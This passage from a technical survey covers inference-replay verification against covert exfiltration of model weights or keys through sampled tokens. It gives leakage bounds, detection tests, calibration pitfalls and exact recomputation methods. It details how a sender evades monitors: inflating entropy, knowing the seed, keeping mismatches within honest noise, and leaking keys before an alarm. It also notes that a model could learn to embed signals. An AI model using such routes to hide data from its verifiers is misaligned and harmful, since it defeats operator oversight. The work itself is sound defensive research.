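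The operator therefore has to count suspicious tokens and respond when there are too many. An attacker who keeps these tokens to 0.5%, the share in honest outputs, can still leak some extra information, because both the tokens and their positions can carry it. Together they could add about 0.06 bits per token, four times the 0.015 bits that the paper's accounting assigns to suspicious tokens. Rinberg and colleagues leave open how to combine evidence from many tokens, a problem that researchers took up in 2026.

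### The 200-fold slowdown

In the main experiment, Rinberg and colleagues took 500 prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations. Four models with 3 to 30 billion weights generated answers of up to 500 tokens, sampled at temperature 1 from only the more probable tokens. The researchers replayed these honest answers and calculated how much an attacker could have hidden without leaving the accepted sets, but they did not carry out an attack.

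For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the result was less than 0.5% of the maximum, which is the logarithm of the vocabulary size. Rinberg and colleagues conclude that replay slows theft by a factor of more than 200, so stealing a 1 TB model from a service that sends 1 TB a day would take over 200 days instead of one. With prompts of 4,000 to 12,000 tokens, the trade-off between leakage and false alarms was slightly worse.

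The paper gives the false-positive rate as below 10⁻² (1%) in the abstract but as 10⁻²% (0.01%) in the introduction. The lower figure is almost certainly the intended one, since the plots show the rate in percent and the abstract is probably missing a percent sign.

Later data support this. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues applied the three classes, with τ = −5, s = 1 and R = 8, to 250 honest answers from Llama 3.2 3B. They drew 1,000 random series of 250 answers from this pool, with replacement, and 98.4% of the series contained a dangerous token, as expected if about four of the 250 answers contained one. Four dangerous tokens in 52,000 tokens is a rate of 0.008%, while a rate of 1% would mean more than 500. Every series for Qwen3-30B-A3B contained a dangerous token, which suggests a rate of at least 0.01% at these settings but does not show how much higher it is.

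At a false-flag rate of 0.01% per token, an honest answer of 500 tokens has a 5% chance of containing a falsely flagged token, and a service that sends 500 billion tokens a day would produce 50 million false flags a day if it checked them all. At a rate of 1%, nearly every honest 500-token answer would contain one.

### Two hundred times slower than what?

The factor of 200 is relative to a thief who can choose any token at every position. That thief would send about 17 bits per token, but the answers would be gibberish, and a simple filter for improbable text would catch them. A more careful thief hides the weights in natural text and can send no more bits per token than the text's entropy. In tests by Karvonen and colleagues, honest answers from Qwen3-30B-A3B had an average surprisal of 0.27 nats per token, which corresponds to an entropy of about 0.39 bits per token.

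Replay limits the thief to 0.5% of 17.2 bits, or 0.086 bits per token. That is about 4.5 times slower than the careful thief, not 200 times. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different prompts. The replay figure is also an upper limit that assumes an accomplice who knows the model's exact probabilities, so the actual slowdown may be larger.

Such rates determine how many days it takes to exfiltrate a model. Assuming 1 TB of text a day at two bytes per token, the daily output is 500 billion tokens. At 0.1 hidden bits per token, this output carries 50 billion hidden bits, or 6.25 GB, a day, so exfiltrating a 1 TB model takes 160 days. The table applies the same calculation to other rates.

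| What the thief can use | Bits per token | Days for 1 TB | Days if the weights are 16 times smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any token | 17.2 | 0.9 | 0.06 |
| Natural text, without replay | 0.39 | 41 | 2.6 |
| Round figure for the example | 0.1 | 160 | 10 |
| Replay limit for Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.086 | 186 | 12 |
| Two choices at 2% of positions | 0.02 | 800 | 50 |

The paper's estimate of over 200 days is slightly longer than the 186 in the table because it is based on 0.5% of the traffic's bytes, or 5 GB a day. Compressing the weights has a far larger effect. A thief who can shrink them 16-fold needs only 12 days at the replay limit.

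An egress limit is still useful alongside replay because it stops a thief from bypassing the checked text and sending the weights directly. Compressing the answers allows a lower limit, but this does not slow a thief who hides data in the choice of tokens, because customers still receive the same number of tokens.

### The security game

Rinberg and colleagues also tried to prove mathematical limits on leakage. They model the theft as a game in which the attacker on the server receives a random string of n bits, standing for weights that cannot be compressed further, and sends an answer of up to ℓ tokens. A warden, representing the verifier, either flags the answer or lets it through. If the answer gets through, the accomplice has to reconstruct the whole string.

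Guessing succeeds with probability 2⁻ⁿ. A policy for the warden is (α, ε)-secure if it flags honest answers with probability at most α and no attacker beats guessing by more than ε. In one version of the game the accomplice knows the seed, and in the other only the attacker does.

Theorem 5.1 covers the version with a known seed. The threshold τ is in bits of surprise per token, so a higher τ is more lenient. The warden accepts an answer of ℓ tokens if its probability is at least 2^(−ℓτ). Probabilities cannot add up to more than one, so at most 2^(ℓτ) answers qualify. Choosing among them conveys at most τ bits per token, and this limit is sound.

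The theorem's guarantee against false alarms is much weaker. For a vocabulary of V tokens, it gives

α = V^ℓ × 2^(−ℓτ) = 2^(ℓ(log₂ V − τ)).

Whenever τ is below log₂ V, this bound is greater than one and so doesn't constrain the probability. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, the guarantee is informative only if τ exceeds 17.2 bits per token, and at such a threshold the attacker can send anything. The proof limits the leak at stricter thresholds, but only the measured false-positive rate shows that honest answers would pass.

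### Two formulas for the same leak

The other two theorems assume that the accomplice doesn't know the seed. They use a simplified model in which each position independently has q permitted tokens with probability p and one otherwise. Rinberg and colleagues suggest p = 0.02 and q = 2, based on the share of tokens that differ on replay.

Theorem 5.3 limits the leak to (p + δ) log₂ q bits per token, where δ is a small margin for attackers who search for answers with unusually many choices. Without δ, the limit is 0.02 bits per token, or one yes-or-no choice every fifty tokens. The theorem requires that the attacker has time for only a limited search, that the random numbers for each token depend on the tokens before it, and that the seed has more bits than the answer. A 500-token answer needs a seed of more than 8,600 bits.

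Theorem 5.2 adds a condition that should make the limit stricter. A trusted system releases the random numbers for each token only after the server has committed to the previous one, so the attacker cannot look ahead. The formula is

log₂ q − h(1−p) − (1−p) log₂(q−1),

where h(x) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability x. For p = 0.02 and q = 2, the result is 0.86 bits per token, 43 times the limit from Theorem 5.3, although the attacker has less freedom.

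The formula is wrong here because it describes a channel that replaces the sender's symbol with a different one 98% of the time. With two symbols, such a channel is almost perfect because the receiver can swap every symbol back. In the paper's model, the seed determines the symbol at 98% of positions, and the proof treats this symbol as random. With two symbols, it matches the sender's choice half the time, so the error rate is 49%. Replacing 0.98 with 0.49 gives 1 − h(0.49), or about 0.0003 bits per token. At that rate, stealing the 1 TB model would take about 150 years.

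That figure depends on all the model's simplifications, so it is not a realistic forecast. The 2% value for p is probably too low, because a verifier has to accept a second token wherever honest servers might disagree, even though they usually agree at these positions on any given replay. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues found that even among the closest ties, honest replays differed at only 10% to 40% of positions. The low value of p may explain why the measured limit of 0.086 bits is about four times what the simplified model predicts.

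Token positions may not be independent either. An attacker who picks the less likely of two admissible tokens changes the text that follows, and can steer it towards passages with more near-ties. The 500-prompt experiment measured admissible sets only in honest answers to ordinary prompts. Rinberg and colleagues acknowledge that specially chosen prompts could widen the channel, and later experiments tested this.

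Rinberg and colleagues expect a skilled attacker to come close to the limit in Theorem 5.1 if the accomplice knows the seed. Without the seed, the accomplice cannot tell which tokens the attacker chose and which the seed determined, and the researchers consider it unclear how to design an efficient code for that case.

### What checking costs

Prefill is three to five times faster than writing, so replaying every answer would add roughly 20% to 33% to the compute used to write the answers, plus the compute needed to process the prompts again. Cryptographic proofs of correct computation would make a trusted replay unnecessary, but they take far more compute. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that takes about 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion weights.

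Checking a random sample takes much less compute than checking every answer. If an attacker has altered 1% of all answers, about 460 random checks have a 99% chance of including at least one altered answer, and 12,460 checks have a 99% chance of including at least 100. The number of checks needed does not grow with traffic. A service that sends 1 TB a day in answers of 2 KB sends 500 million answers a day, so even 100,000 daily checks would cover only 0.02% of them and add less than 0.01% to the compute used to generate them.

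Sampling works against the theft of weights because the thief has to send so many messages. But a password fits in a single message, which a check of that size would miss 4,999 times out of 5,000. Sampling also finds an altered answer only after the company has sent it. To block altered answers, the company would have to replay every answer before sending it and generate a new one if the check failed. The company would then pay the full cost of replaying, and customers would have to wait.

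For flagged answers, Rinberg and colleagues suggest slowing down the affected accounts, isolating the machines involved and having staff review the cases. Because such reviews expose private conversations, the researchers propose first counting suspicious tokens under temporary pseudonyms and looking more closely only when a count exceeds a set limit.

The verifier must reproduce the sampling software exactly, which can be difficult. In some programs, such as Ollama, the sampler skips the random draw if only one token remains after filtering. If the verifier makes that draw anyway, its later draws won't match the original ones. Companies also speed up text generation with speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them together. This often doubles or triples the speed, so giving it up to simplify verification would cost companies far more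 than the replay itself.

Neither team tested replay with speculative decoding. Karvonen and colleagues outline a version in which the server records whether the large model accepted each drafted token, replaced it or added one of its own. Some variants of speculative decoding accept any drafted token to which the large model assigns a high enough probability, which would give an attacker more tokens to choose from.

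Two remedies could shrink the set of admissible tokens. Rinberg and colleagues suggest that the server break near-ties by a fixed rule, such as alphabetical order, which would take some extra computation during generation. Removing the rounding differences altogether would leave one admissible token per position, and several teams have since worked on exact recomputation. Neither remedy helps if the model itself has learned to put a signal in its answers, because replaying the model would reproduce the signal.

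## Slow leaks and high-entropy prompts: the replay bound tested, 2026

Two papers in 2026 tested the 200-fold slowdown that Rinberg and colleagues had estimated. One examined how much an accomplice could increase the leak by choosing the prompts, and the other examined how to combine weak evidence from many answers.

### Less predictable text leaks more

In *Adversarial Entropy Inflation Against Gumbel-Based Inference Verification*, Kezins (2026) had six models write text less predictable than ordinary conversation. Kezins found that this roughly doubled how much data a sender could hide within the admissible set, the tokens a verifier accepts as explainable by rounding noise.

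| Model | Ordinary prompts: bits per token | Slowdown | Less predictable text: bits per token | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.085 | 201 times | 0.160 | 106 times |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.067 | 254 times | 0.146 | 117 times |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.068 | 252 times | 0.183 | 93 times |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.093 | 186 times | 0.167 | 104 times |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.119 | 146 times | 0.286 | 60 times |
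| Qwen3-32B | 0.070 | 248 times | 0.145 | 118 times |

Qwen3-30B-A3B, the model behind the 200-fold estimate, reached only 146-fold even with ordinary prompts. Rinberg and colleagues had searched many settings for the one that leaked least, which may explain the difference. On a service that sends 500 billion tokens a day, stealing a 1 TB model would take 134 days at 0.119 bits per token and 56 days at 0.286. Compressing the weights 16-fold would cut the 56 days to three and a half.

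These times assume that all traffic is such text and that the accomplice reads all of it. An accomplice whose accounts receive 1% of the answers would need about 15 years instead of 56 days. The slowdown is also measured against a thief who can pick any token. Unpredictable text lets a thief hide more data even without replay, so the benefit of replay may have shrunk less than the table suggests. Kezins does not report the entropy of the texts, which would settle this.

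Entropy matters because rounding can change the outcome only when two tokens nearly tie. At temperature 1, the chance that the two highest sums of logit and noise lie within a small distance g of each other is about

g × (1 − Σ pᵢ²),

where pᵢ is the probability of token i. The expression in brackets is the chance that two independent draws would produce different tokens. It is 0.02 if one token has a probability of 99%, 0.49 for the three-token vocabulary from the first section, and 0.99 for 100 equally likely tokens. For g = 0.02, near-ties therefore occur at 0.04%, 1% and 2% of positions.

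The bracket cannot exceed 1, so a verifier with a narrow tolerance is fairly safe even when the text is completely random. If it accepts only tokens within 0.035 of the highest sum, a sender can hide at most about 0.036 bits per token on average. With a tolerance of 3.5, up to 32 other tokens can qualify per position on average, which leaves room for several bits. But a verifier can't make its tolerance much narrower than the rounding noise of honest servers without raising false alarms.

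### Thresholds that follow entropy

Kezins proposes that the verifier adjust its threshold to the entropy at each position, but does not test this. The available evidence suggests that rounding noise is not much smaller where the text is unpredictable. The idea would be simplest to apply if it were, because the verifier could then be stricter there without raising more false alarms. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared the probabilities that two programs computed for 12 million tokens with the same model. It expressed each difference in log-odds, which removes the direct effect of a token's probability. The typical difference varied by less than a factor of two between tokens given a probability near 1 and tokens given a low one. The two programs differed more than two runs of the same server would, so the pattern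 may not hold exactly for such runs.

If the noise is about equal everywhere, honest replays disagree more often in unpredictable text because near-ties are more common there. A stricter threshold at those positions would limit the leak but flag more honest answers, such as replies to a customer who asks for random passwords. In a companion paper, Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues pursue a threshold that keeps the false-alarm rate equal at all levels of entropy. Such a threshold would probably have to be more lenient where Kezins found the largest leak.

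The problem extends beyond weight theft. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* (Petrie and Mühlhäuser, 2026) proposes a way for two parties to check an agreement on AI computing without trusting each other's hardware. All traffic passes through a device that records it, and the inspected party must show that a permitted computation predicts randomly chosen outputs well. Less predictable outputs leave more bandwidth for results from undeclared work, so, as Kezins points out, this design depends on entropy in the same way.

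### Why an alarm on single tokens fails

A patient thief can hide so little in each answer that no single token looks unusual. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues first tested the simplest defense, raising an alarm at the first token that Rinberg and colleagues would class as dangerous. This alarm will eventually go off even on an honest server. If 1.6% of honest answers contain a dangerous token, half of all honest streams trigger the alarm within 43 answers. Reducing the rate to 0.01% raises that number only to about 6,900, which a large service sends in about a second.

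In tests on four models, the alarm also missed every stream from a sender who was leaking data without knowing the seed, yet it went off in nearly all honest streams of 250 answers. It reacts only to mismatched tokens with a low logit rank, which honest sampling occasionally produces and this sender never did. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Rinberg and colleagues, who did not propose this alarm rule and had a separate class for suspicious tokens that an operator could count.

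### Evidence that builds up

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues developed a test that treats each answer as a whole. The verifier replays the answer and records every mismatch together with its margin, the gap between the two highest sums in the replay. A mismatch is easy to attribute to rounding at a margin of 0.01 but not at a margin of 2. The test tracks seven events. The first occurs if an answer contains any mismatch, and the other six each require a mismatch with a margin above a set threshold, ranging from about 0.04 to about 2.2. Each answer counts once per event, so dependence between tokens within an answer does not matter.

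The operator first needs to know how often honest answers trigger each event. The researchers used 125 honest answers to set the margin levels and another 125 to count the events. Because a small sample can make an event look rarer than it is, they replaced each measured rate with a cautious upper limit, q. This limit is 5.6% even for an event that none of the 125 answers triggered.

For each event, the evidence against the server starts at 1. After every answer the test multiplies it by

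1 + λ(A − q),

where A is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not, and λ is a stake that the test chooses before it sees the answer. The stake depends on r, an estimate of the event's rate in this stream. After n answers of which k triggered the event, r = (k + ½)/(n + 1). If r is no higher than q, the stake is zero and the evidence stays the same. Otherwise an event multiplies the evidence by r/q, and an answer without it multiplies the evidence by (1 − r)/(1 − q). A cap on the stake ensures that no answer can cut the evidence by more than half.

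Suppose q is 10%. The cap then applies whenever r is above 55% and fixes the two factors at 5.5 and 0.5. The table shows a compromised server that triggers the event in five of its first six answers.

| Answer | Estimated rate beforehand | Event? | Factor | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | yes | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 75% | yes | 5.5 | 27.5 |
| 3 | 83% | no | 0.5 | 13.8 |
| 4 | 63% | yes | 5.5 | 75.6 |
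| 5 | 70% | yes | 5.5 | 416 |
| 6 | 75% | yes | 5.5 | 2,288 |

The alarm goes off when the average evidence for the seven events reaches 200. After the sixth answer, this one event lifts the average to at least 327, even if the evidence for the other six has fallen to zero. With averaging, the operator doesn't have to guess whether a thief will cause many narrow mismatches or a few wide ones.

On an honest server that triggers no events at first, the evidence falls to 0.56, 0.46, 0.43 and 0.42 after the first four answers. By then the estimated rate has fallen to 10%, so the test stops betting and the evidence stays at 0.42 until events become more frequent.

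### Why false alarms stay rare

Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, interpret evidence of this kind as the wealth of a gambler who starts with one dollar. Here the gambler bets that the server is compromised. If an honest server triggers an event with probability at most q, the factor multiplying the gambler's wealth averages at most 1, so the gambler can't expect to profit when the server is honest.

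Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville proved in 1939, limits how often such a gambler can get rich. Suppose the gambler quits on reaching $200, and let P be the probability of ever getting there. The gambler's average final wealth is then at least $200 × P. That average can't exceed the $1 the gambler started with, however long the game lasts, because further rounds of an unfavourable game can't raise it. P is therefore at most 1/200, or 0.5%. An operator can check the evidence after every answer, for years, and the total risk of a false alarm will stay within that limit.

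The researchers chose the upper limits on the honest rates so that the chance of the limits being wrong adds at most another 0.5%, which brings the total risk of a false alarm to at most 1% over the monitor's whole life. An operator who ran a separate monitor on each of 1,000 servers could still get up to ten false alarms on average. Raising the alarm level a thousandfold, to 200,000, would cut this to about five and delay detection by only about four events at a factor of 5.5 per event. The remaining five come from possible errors in the limits, which a higher alarm level does not reduce.

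### Catching a sender without the seed

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested two kinds of sender. The first controls the server's choice of tokens but doesn't know the seed. Keeping the seed from this sender requires either a separate, trusted component to make the random draws or a protocol that reveals the seed only after the server has committed to its answer. The last column uses each model's average answer length to estimate how much the sender had hidden by the time of the alarm.

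| Model | Hidden bits per token | Median answers until alarm | Hidden bits by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.105 | 6 | 130 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.183 | 9 | 740 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.159 | 10 | 500 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.120 | 14 | 470 |

The test caught this sender in all 1,000 streams for every model and raised no alarm in the honest streams. With the honest answers in their original order, the evidence never rose above about 1.2. The researchers drew all the streams from the same 250 answers per model, so the result is less broad than one from 1,000 independent streams would be. They also ran one request at a time, whereas a commercial server processes many together, which adds rounding noise.

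Counting only replayed answers also makes the test look more effective than it is. If a service replays one answer in 5,000, as in the earlier example, it sends 70,000 answers for every 14 it checks. A sender using Qwen3-30B-A3B could have hidden about 290 KB in those 70,000 answers, which is negligible next to a terabyte but enough for thousands of passwords.

### When the sender knows the seed

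The second sender knows the seed, so it can keep its mismatches to places where honest mismatches are common. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues consider this the more cautious assumption, because the seed may not stay secret on a fully compromised server. They tested three leakage rates on each model. The table shows how many streams the test caught within 250 answers, alongside the mismatches on honest servers.

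| Model | Honest tokens that mismatch | Honest answers with a mismatch | Caught at the lowest rate | Caught at the middle rate | Caught at the highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.40% | 41% | 0% (0.007 bits per token) | 46% (0.018) | 100% (0.036) |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.55% | 79% | 6% (0.010) | 100% (0.026) | 100% (0.047) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1.65% | 75% | 0% (0.007) | 0% (0.017) | 0% (0.030) |
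| OLMoE-1B-7B | 1.75% | 87% | 0% (0.010) | 0% (0.024) | 2% (0.046) |

The test thus caught every stream from Qwen3-32B at 0.026 bits per token but none from Qwen3-30B-A3B at 0.030. The width of the margins in honest mismatches matters more here than the share of honest answers with a mismatch, which is slightly higher for Qwen3-32B and so does not explain the result. In all four models, mismatches become much rarer as the margin grows, but they remain more common at wide margins in Qwen3-30B-A3B and OLMoE. This raises the calibrated limits for wide-margin mismatches, so the sender's mismatches no longer stand out.

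Both models are mixtures of experts. According to *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025), rounding differences that change which experts are chosen can grow into large changes in the output. Yu and colleagues measured the effect on an older pair of Qwen models. The logits of the mixture-of-experts model differed between the two programs with a standard deviation of 0.34, compared with 0.08 for an ordinary (dense) model. The difference exceeded 0.5 for 9.9% of the values in the first model and 0.003% in the second.

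Different routing is only part of the cause. At the 8% of positions where both programs picked the same experts in every layer, the standard deviation was still 0.24. Routing differences earlier in the text may account for some of this variation, but Yu and colleagues could not isolate them. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues likewise warn that their four models differ in too many ways to identify architecture as the cause. They advise calibrating each combination of model and serving software separately.

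More calibration data would make the test more sensitive. If 20% of 125 honest answers trigger an event, the upper limit on the honest rate is roughly a third, and a sender can trigger it that often without adding to the evidence. With 10,000 honest answers, the limit would be about 21%. But the test could not detect a sender whose answers trigger every event as rarely as honest ones do, no matter how much data it used.

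In both tests, the accomplice also needed log-probabilities to read the message. In August 2026, Anthropic's standard interface did not return them, OpenAI did not list them among the features of GPT-5.6, and Google had marked them as deprecated for Gemini 3. Withholding them stops the accomplice in these tests from reading the message, but Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues note that a slower code could work from the text alone.

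### A key and a terabyte

How much an undetected leak of 0.03 bits per token matters depends on what the thief wants. Leaking a 256-bit encryption key takes about 8,500 tokens, or 31 answers of the average length that Qwen3-30B-A3B wrote in these tests. Leaking a 1 TB model takes about 270 trillion tokens, which is the example service's entire output for almost a year and a half, or for 33 days if the thief compresses the weights 16-fold.

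A sender can steal a key before it is caught. On Qwen3-32B at 0.026 bits per token, the median alarm came after 85 answers, by which time the sender had hidden almost 1,000 bits, enough for nearly four keys. The test can therefore limit the theft of weights, but operators have to keep passwords and keys away from the inference server by other means.

### When the calibration breaks

The 1% guarantee holds only if honest traffic during monitoring resembles the traffic used for calibration, which requires the same mix of prompts, model, hardware and serving software. The server also must not have been leaking during calibration. Otherwise, the normal rate will include the leak, and the test will detect it only if it grows.

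A change in what customers ask for can break the guarantee without any attack. If honest answers begin to trigger the event in the example 20% of the time, against a limit of 10%, the evidence grows by about 4.5% per answer and sets off an alarm after a few hundred answers. The less predictable text that Kezins studied could cause such a shift because it produces more near-ties. Also calibrating on that text would prevent the false alarms, but it would raise the limits for everyone and make theft harder to detect. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues suggest calibrating separately for different kinds of prompt.

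A similar choice arises with hardware. When Karvonen and colleagues counted output from two types of graphics chip as honest, the range of normal noise for Qwen3-30B-A3B was too wide for their test to reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 in place of 1.0. With matching hardware, the test needed only a few thousand tokens to detect the change. They left one program out of the honest group because its deviations on this model were as large as those from storing part of the model's working memory in eight bits. An operator with a mixed fleet can calibrate each type of machine separately, but must repeat the work after every software update.

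The test also reacts slowly to a server that starts leaking late, because it estimates the event's rate from all earlier answers. Suppose a server has sent 10,000 answers without leaking, 5% of which triggered the event, and an intruder then raises the rate to 50%. The estimate passes the 10% limit only after 1,250 more answers, and the test does not begin to bet until then. In the experiments, the leak began with the first answer, so they did not measure this delay. Restarting the test regularly would shorten the delay, but each restart adds another chance of a false alarm.

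## Removing rounding noise by exact recomputation, 2025 to 2026

The tests in the previous two sections tolerate some mismatches because honest servers also produce them, so a careful sender can avoid detection by staying within that allowance. A verifier that could reproduce every answer bit for bit would not need to allow mismatches or calibrate an error rate.

Engineers have tried to make recomputation exact by writing software whose rounding does not depend on how busy the server is, by recording the conditions of each computation so that a verifier can recreate them, and by calculating with integers, whose sums are the same in any order.

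### Why two runs differ

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) showed that the parallel design of GPUs is rarely the reason a model's results vary from run to run. The same matrix multiplication, repeated 1,000 times on one GPU, gave identical bits every time. Many programmers had blamed parallelism because, if each of a chip's many cores added its part of a sum as soon as it finished, the order of addition would change between runs.

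Rounding usually varies because the size of the batch, the group of requests a server processes together, changes with the number of customers waiting. For each operation, the software picks a kernel (a small GPU program) that suits the batch size. With a large batch, each core can add up whole rows of products alone. With a small batch, that would leave many cores idle, so the kernel splits each long sum among several cores and adds the partial sums at the end. Grouping the additions differently changes the rounding, so a customer's answer can depend on how busy the server is.

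Thinking Machines Lab ran the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times on a Qwen3 model with 235 billion weights, using greedy decoding, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens. After that, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

Hardware also causes differences. Tensor cores, the parts of an NVIDIA chip that multiply matrices, add several products in one step. According to Cankaya, each step on the A100 combines eight products with the running total, aligns them to the largest exponent and cuts off every bit outside a 26-bit window. Small products can therefore be lost when another grouping would have kept them, like the two ones added to 256 in the first section. Software can't change the grouping within a step. In Cankaya's tests, the H100 and H200 gave identical results, but the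 A100's results differed from the H100's and from those of the A40, which belongs to the same NVIDIA generation, Ampere.

Chips also approximate functions such as exponentials and square roots with built-in tables, and the results can be off by up to two units in the last binary digit. Software versions affect results too. One model's internal values changed by 1% to 5% between versions 11.8 and 12.1 of CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform.

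All these differences are repeatable, so anyone who recreates the conditions gets the same bits. The only true randomness Cankaya found came from atomic additions, in which cores add to a shared total in whatever order they finish. These additions occurred only in certain kernels that unpack weights stored as integers. Qwen3 8B gave varying results with one of these kernels but identical results with a different kernel for the same format. Atomic additions are more common in training, which Cankaya did not test.

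### Kernels that ignore the batch

A batch-invariant kernel adds each request's numbers in the same order whatever else is in the batch. Suppose a model combines information from 1,000 earlier tokens. An ordinary kernel splits them into four groups of 250 to keep four cores busy, but might use two groups of 500 with another batch. Thinking Machines Lab fixed the group size instead of the number of groups. With groups of 256, the kernel always forms three full groups and one of 232. When the lab used such kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

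Cankaya and others report that the approach reduces throughput by about 20%, but that figure is for matrix multiplication alone. When Thinking Machines Lab tested a whole server with kernels that were not yet optimised, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26, a 38% drop in throughput. The developers of SGLang, a widely used program for serving models, adopted the approach within weeks, as described in LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). vLLM also added a batch-invariant mode.

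Later measurements of these modes were less favourable. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) found that a batch-invariant matrix multiplication reached 194 trillion operations per second on their GPU, compared with 527 trillion for NVIDIA's library. They also showed that a single customer can slow down everyone else. When one of 11 simultaneous requests needed an exact result, SGLang ran the whole batch in deterministic mode, and throughput fell from 931 to 415 tokens per second.

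Researchers then looked for ways to keep the fast kernels. Many fast kernels give a request the same result at any position in the batch, as long as the batch size stays the same. *CoRun* (2026) therefore pads batches to a repeatable shape, and *BlockLock* (2026) also fixes the shape rather than the arithmetic. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) observed in *Detent* that many fast kernels are batch-invariant by themselves, and that the batch affects the result only through the choice of kernel. For the attention layers of Llama 3.1 70B, only three of the 26 values that determine this choice depended on the batch. Detent finds the batch-dependent values and fixes them before the server starts.

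| Method | Test | Time relative to the ordinary engine |
|---|---|---|
| First batch-invariant kernels, Thinking Machines Lab | Qwen3-8B on one GPU | 1.6 times |
| SGLang's deterministic mode, measured by Gond and colleagues | 11 requests, one of which needs an exact result | 2.2 times |
| vLLM's batch-invariant mode, measured in *BlockLock* | Qwen3-8B and 14B, four requests at a time | more than 2 times |
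| Fixed batch shape, *BlockLock* | the same | 1.05 to 1.07 times |
| Deterministic modes of SGLang and vLLM, measured by Xin and colleagues | Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-30B-A3B on four H100 chips | 1.67 to 10.3 times |
| Fixed choice of kernel, Xin and colleagues | the same | 1.04 to 1.17 times |

Detent's figures are for servers whose operators have tuned the fixed values for the current load. Using one setting for all loads of the same type adds 1% to 3% to the running time, but using a setting tuned for a different type of traffic can more than quadruple it.

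The Chinese company DeepSeek built batch invariance into a leading model from the start. Its report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), describes two attention kernels, one that processes a whole sequence on a single core group and another that spreads a sequence over several groups when some would otherwise be idle. DeepSeek designed the second kernel to add in the same order as the first, so the server can switch between them without changing any bit of the output. The company calls the overhead of batch-invariant generation negligible but gives no percentage. It also removed atomic additions from training.

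AI companies have their own reason to want exact recomputation. In reinforcement learning, one program runs the model to generate many answers, and another recomputes the probabilities of those answers for training. If the two programs round differently, training can become unstable. Xin and colleagues found that a trainer matched the ordinary server's probabilities exactly for only 1% to 48% of tokens, and a training run with those mismatches collapsed. With Detent, every token matched and the run stayed stable, but generating the answers took 3% longer.

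### Recording the conditions

Batch-invariant kernels require new software for each operation. Cankaya instead left the existing software unchanged and listed what a verifier must know to repeat a computation exactly: the chip model, the weights in the format used, how the work is divided among chips, the software versions, and the batch size at each forward pass (one run of the data through the model). Only the batch size normally changes while a server is running, so the operator has to log just one extra integer per pass. If a pass mixes new prompts with answers in progress, the log must also include the type and length of each entry.

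Cankaya tested models from the Mistral, Qwen, Kimi, DeepSeek and GLM families in formats from BF16 down to 4-bit integers, mostly with prompts of about 10,000 tokens. With the conditions fixed, repeated runs matched exactly unless the software used atomic additions. This also held for mixture-of-experts models, which caused the most trouble for the statistical tests. The number and length of other customers' requests affected the result, but their content never did.

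Statistical replay recomputes a finished answer in one parallel pass, which on GPUs is three to five times faster than generating it token by token. With ordinary software, exact replay loses this speedup because the parallel pass adds numbers in a different order, so the verifier has to repeat the original steps. Thinking Machines Lab and Xin and colleagues designed their kernels to give the same bits in both modes, which restores the speedup.

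The verifier also needs the same type of chip as the one that produced the original output. When Cankaya replayed A100 results on an H100, a false claim about the batch size changed the output no more than the change of hardware did. A different method of computing attention was still detectable, because it changed the output five to ten times as much as the hardware did.

### Emulating a GPU on ordinary processors

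A verifier who does not have the right chip, or does not trust it, can simulate its arithmetic on an ordinary processor (CPU). *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores* (2025) worked out how four generations of data-centre chips, from the V100 to the B200, add products internally. The researchers fed the chips inputs designed to expose rounding, built software models from the results, and corrected the models until they matched the hardware on ten million random inputs. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) used similar tests and exactly reproduced FP16, BF16 and FP8 matrix multiplications from three NVIDIA chip designs on a CPU.

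Cankaya extended this to the rest of a language model. His emulator copies each rounding step of the tensor cores, the order in which the software combines their results, and the way the compiler merges a multiplication and an addition into one operation that rounds only once. To reproduce the chips' approximate exponentials, he recorded the result for every possible 32-bit input in a 4 GB table.

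He tested the emulator on Qwen3-4B, a small model with 36 layers.

| What the emulator reproduced | Chips | Differences |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward block | A100, L40, L40S, H100 | none |
| Attention block, 4,000 tokens | A100 | none in 71 million values |
| Whole model, one forward pass | A100 | none |
| Last step of the feed-forward block, 100 tokens, NVIDIA's closed library | H100 | 37.9% of values |

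The failure in the last row comes from a family of proprietary kernels whose order of addition Cankaya had not worked out. The failure disappeared at 250 tokens. Exact recomputation requires knowing which kernel ran. When an L40 used NVIDIA's closed library on 256 tokens, an emulator built for the company's open library got 71% of the values in one step wrong, typically by only one or two units in the last digit. Cankaya therefore catalogued the kernels that the closed library uses for each matrix size.

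The emulator does not yet cover mixtures of experts, which most leading models use. Cankaya inspected the code of one such model and found no type of arithmetic that the emulator lacks, but he has not run the model. The emulator is also untested on training and on chips from other manufacturers.

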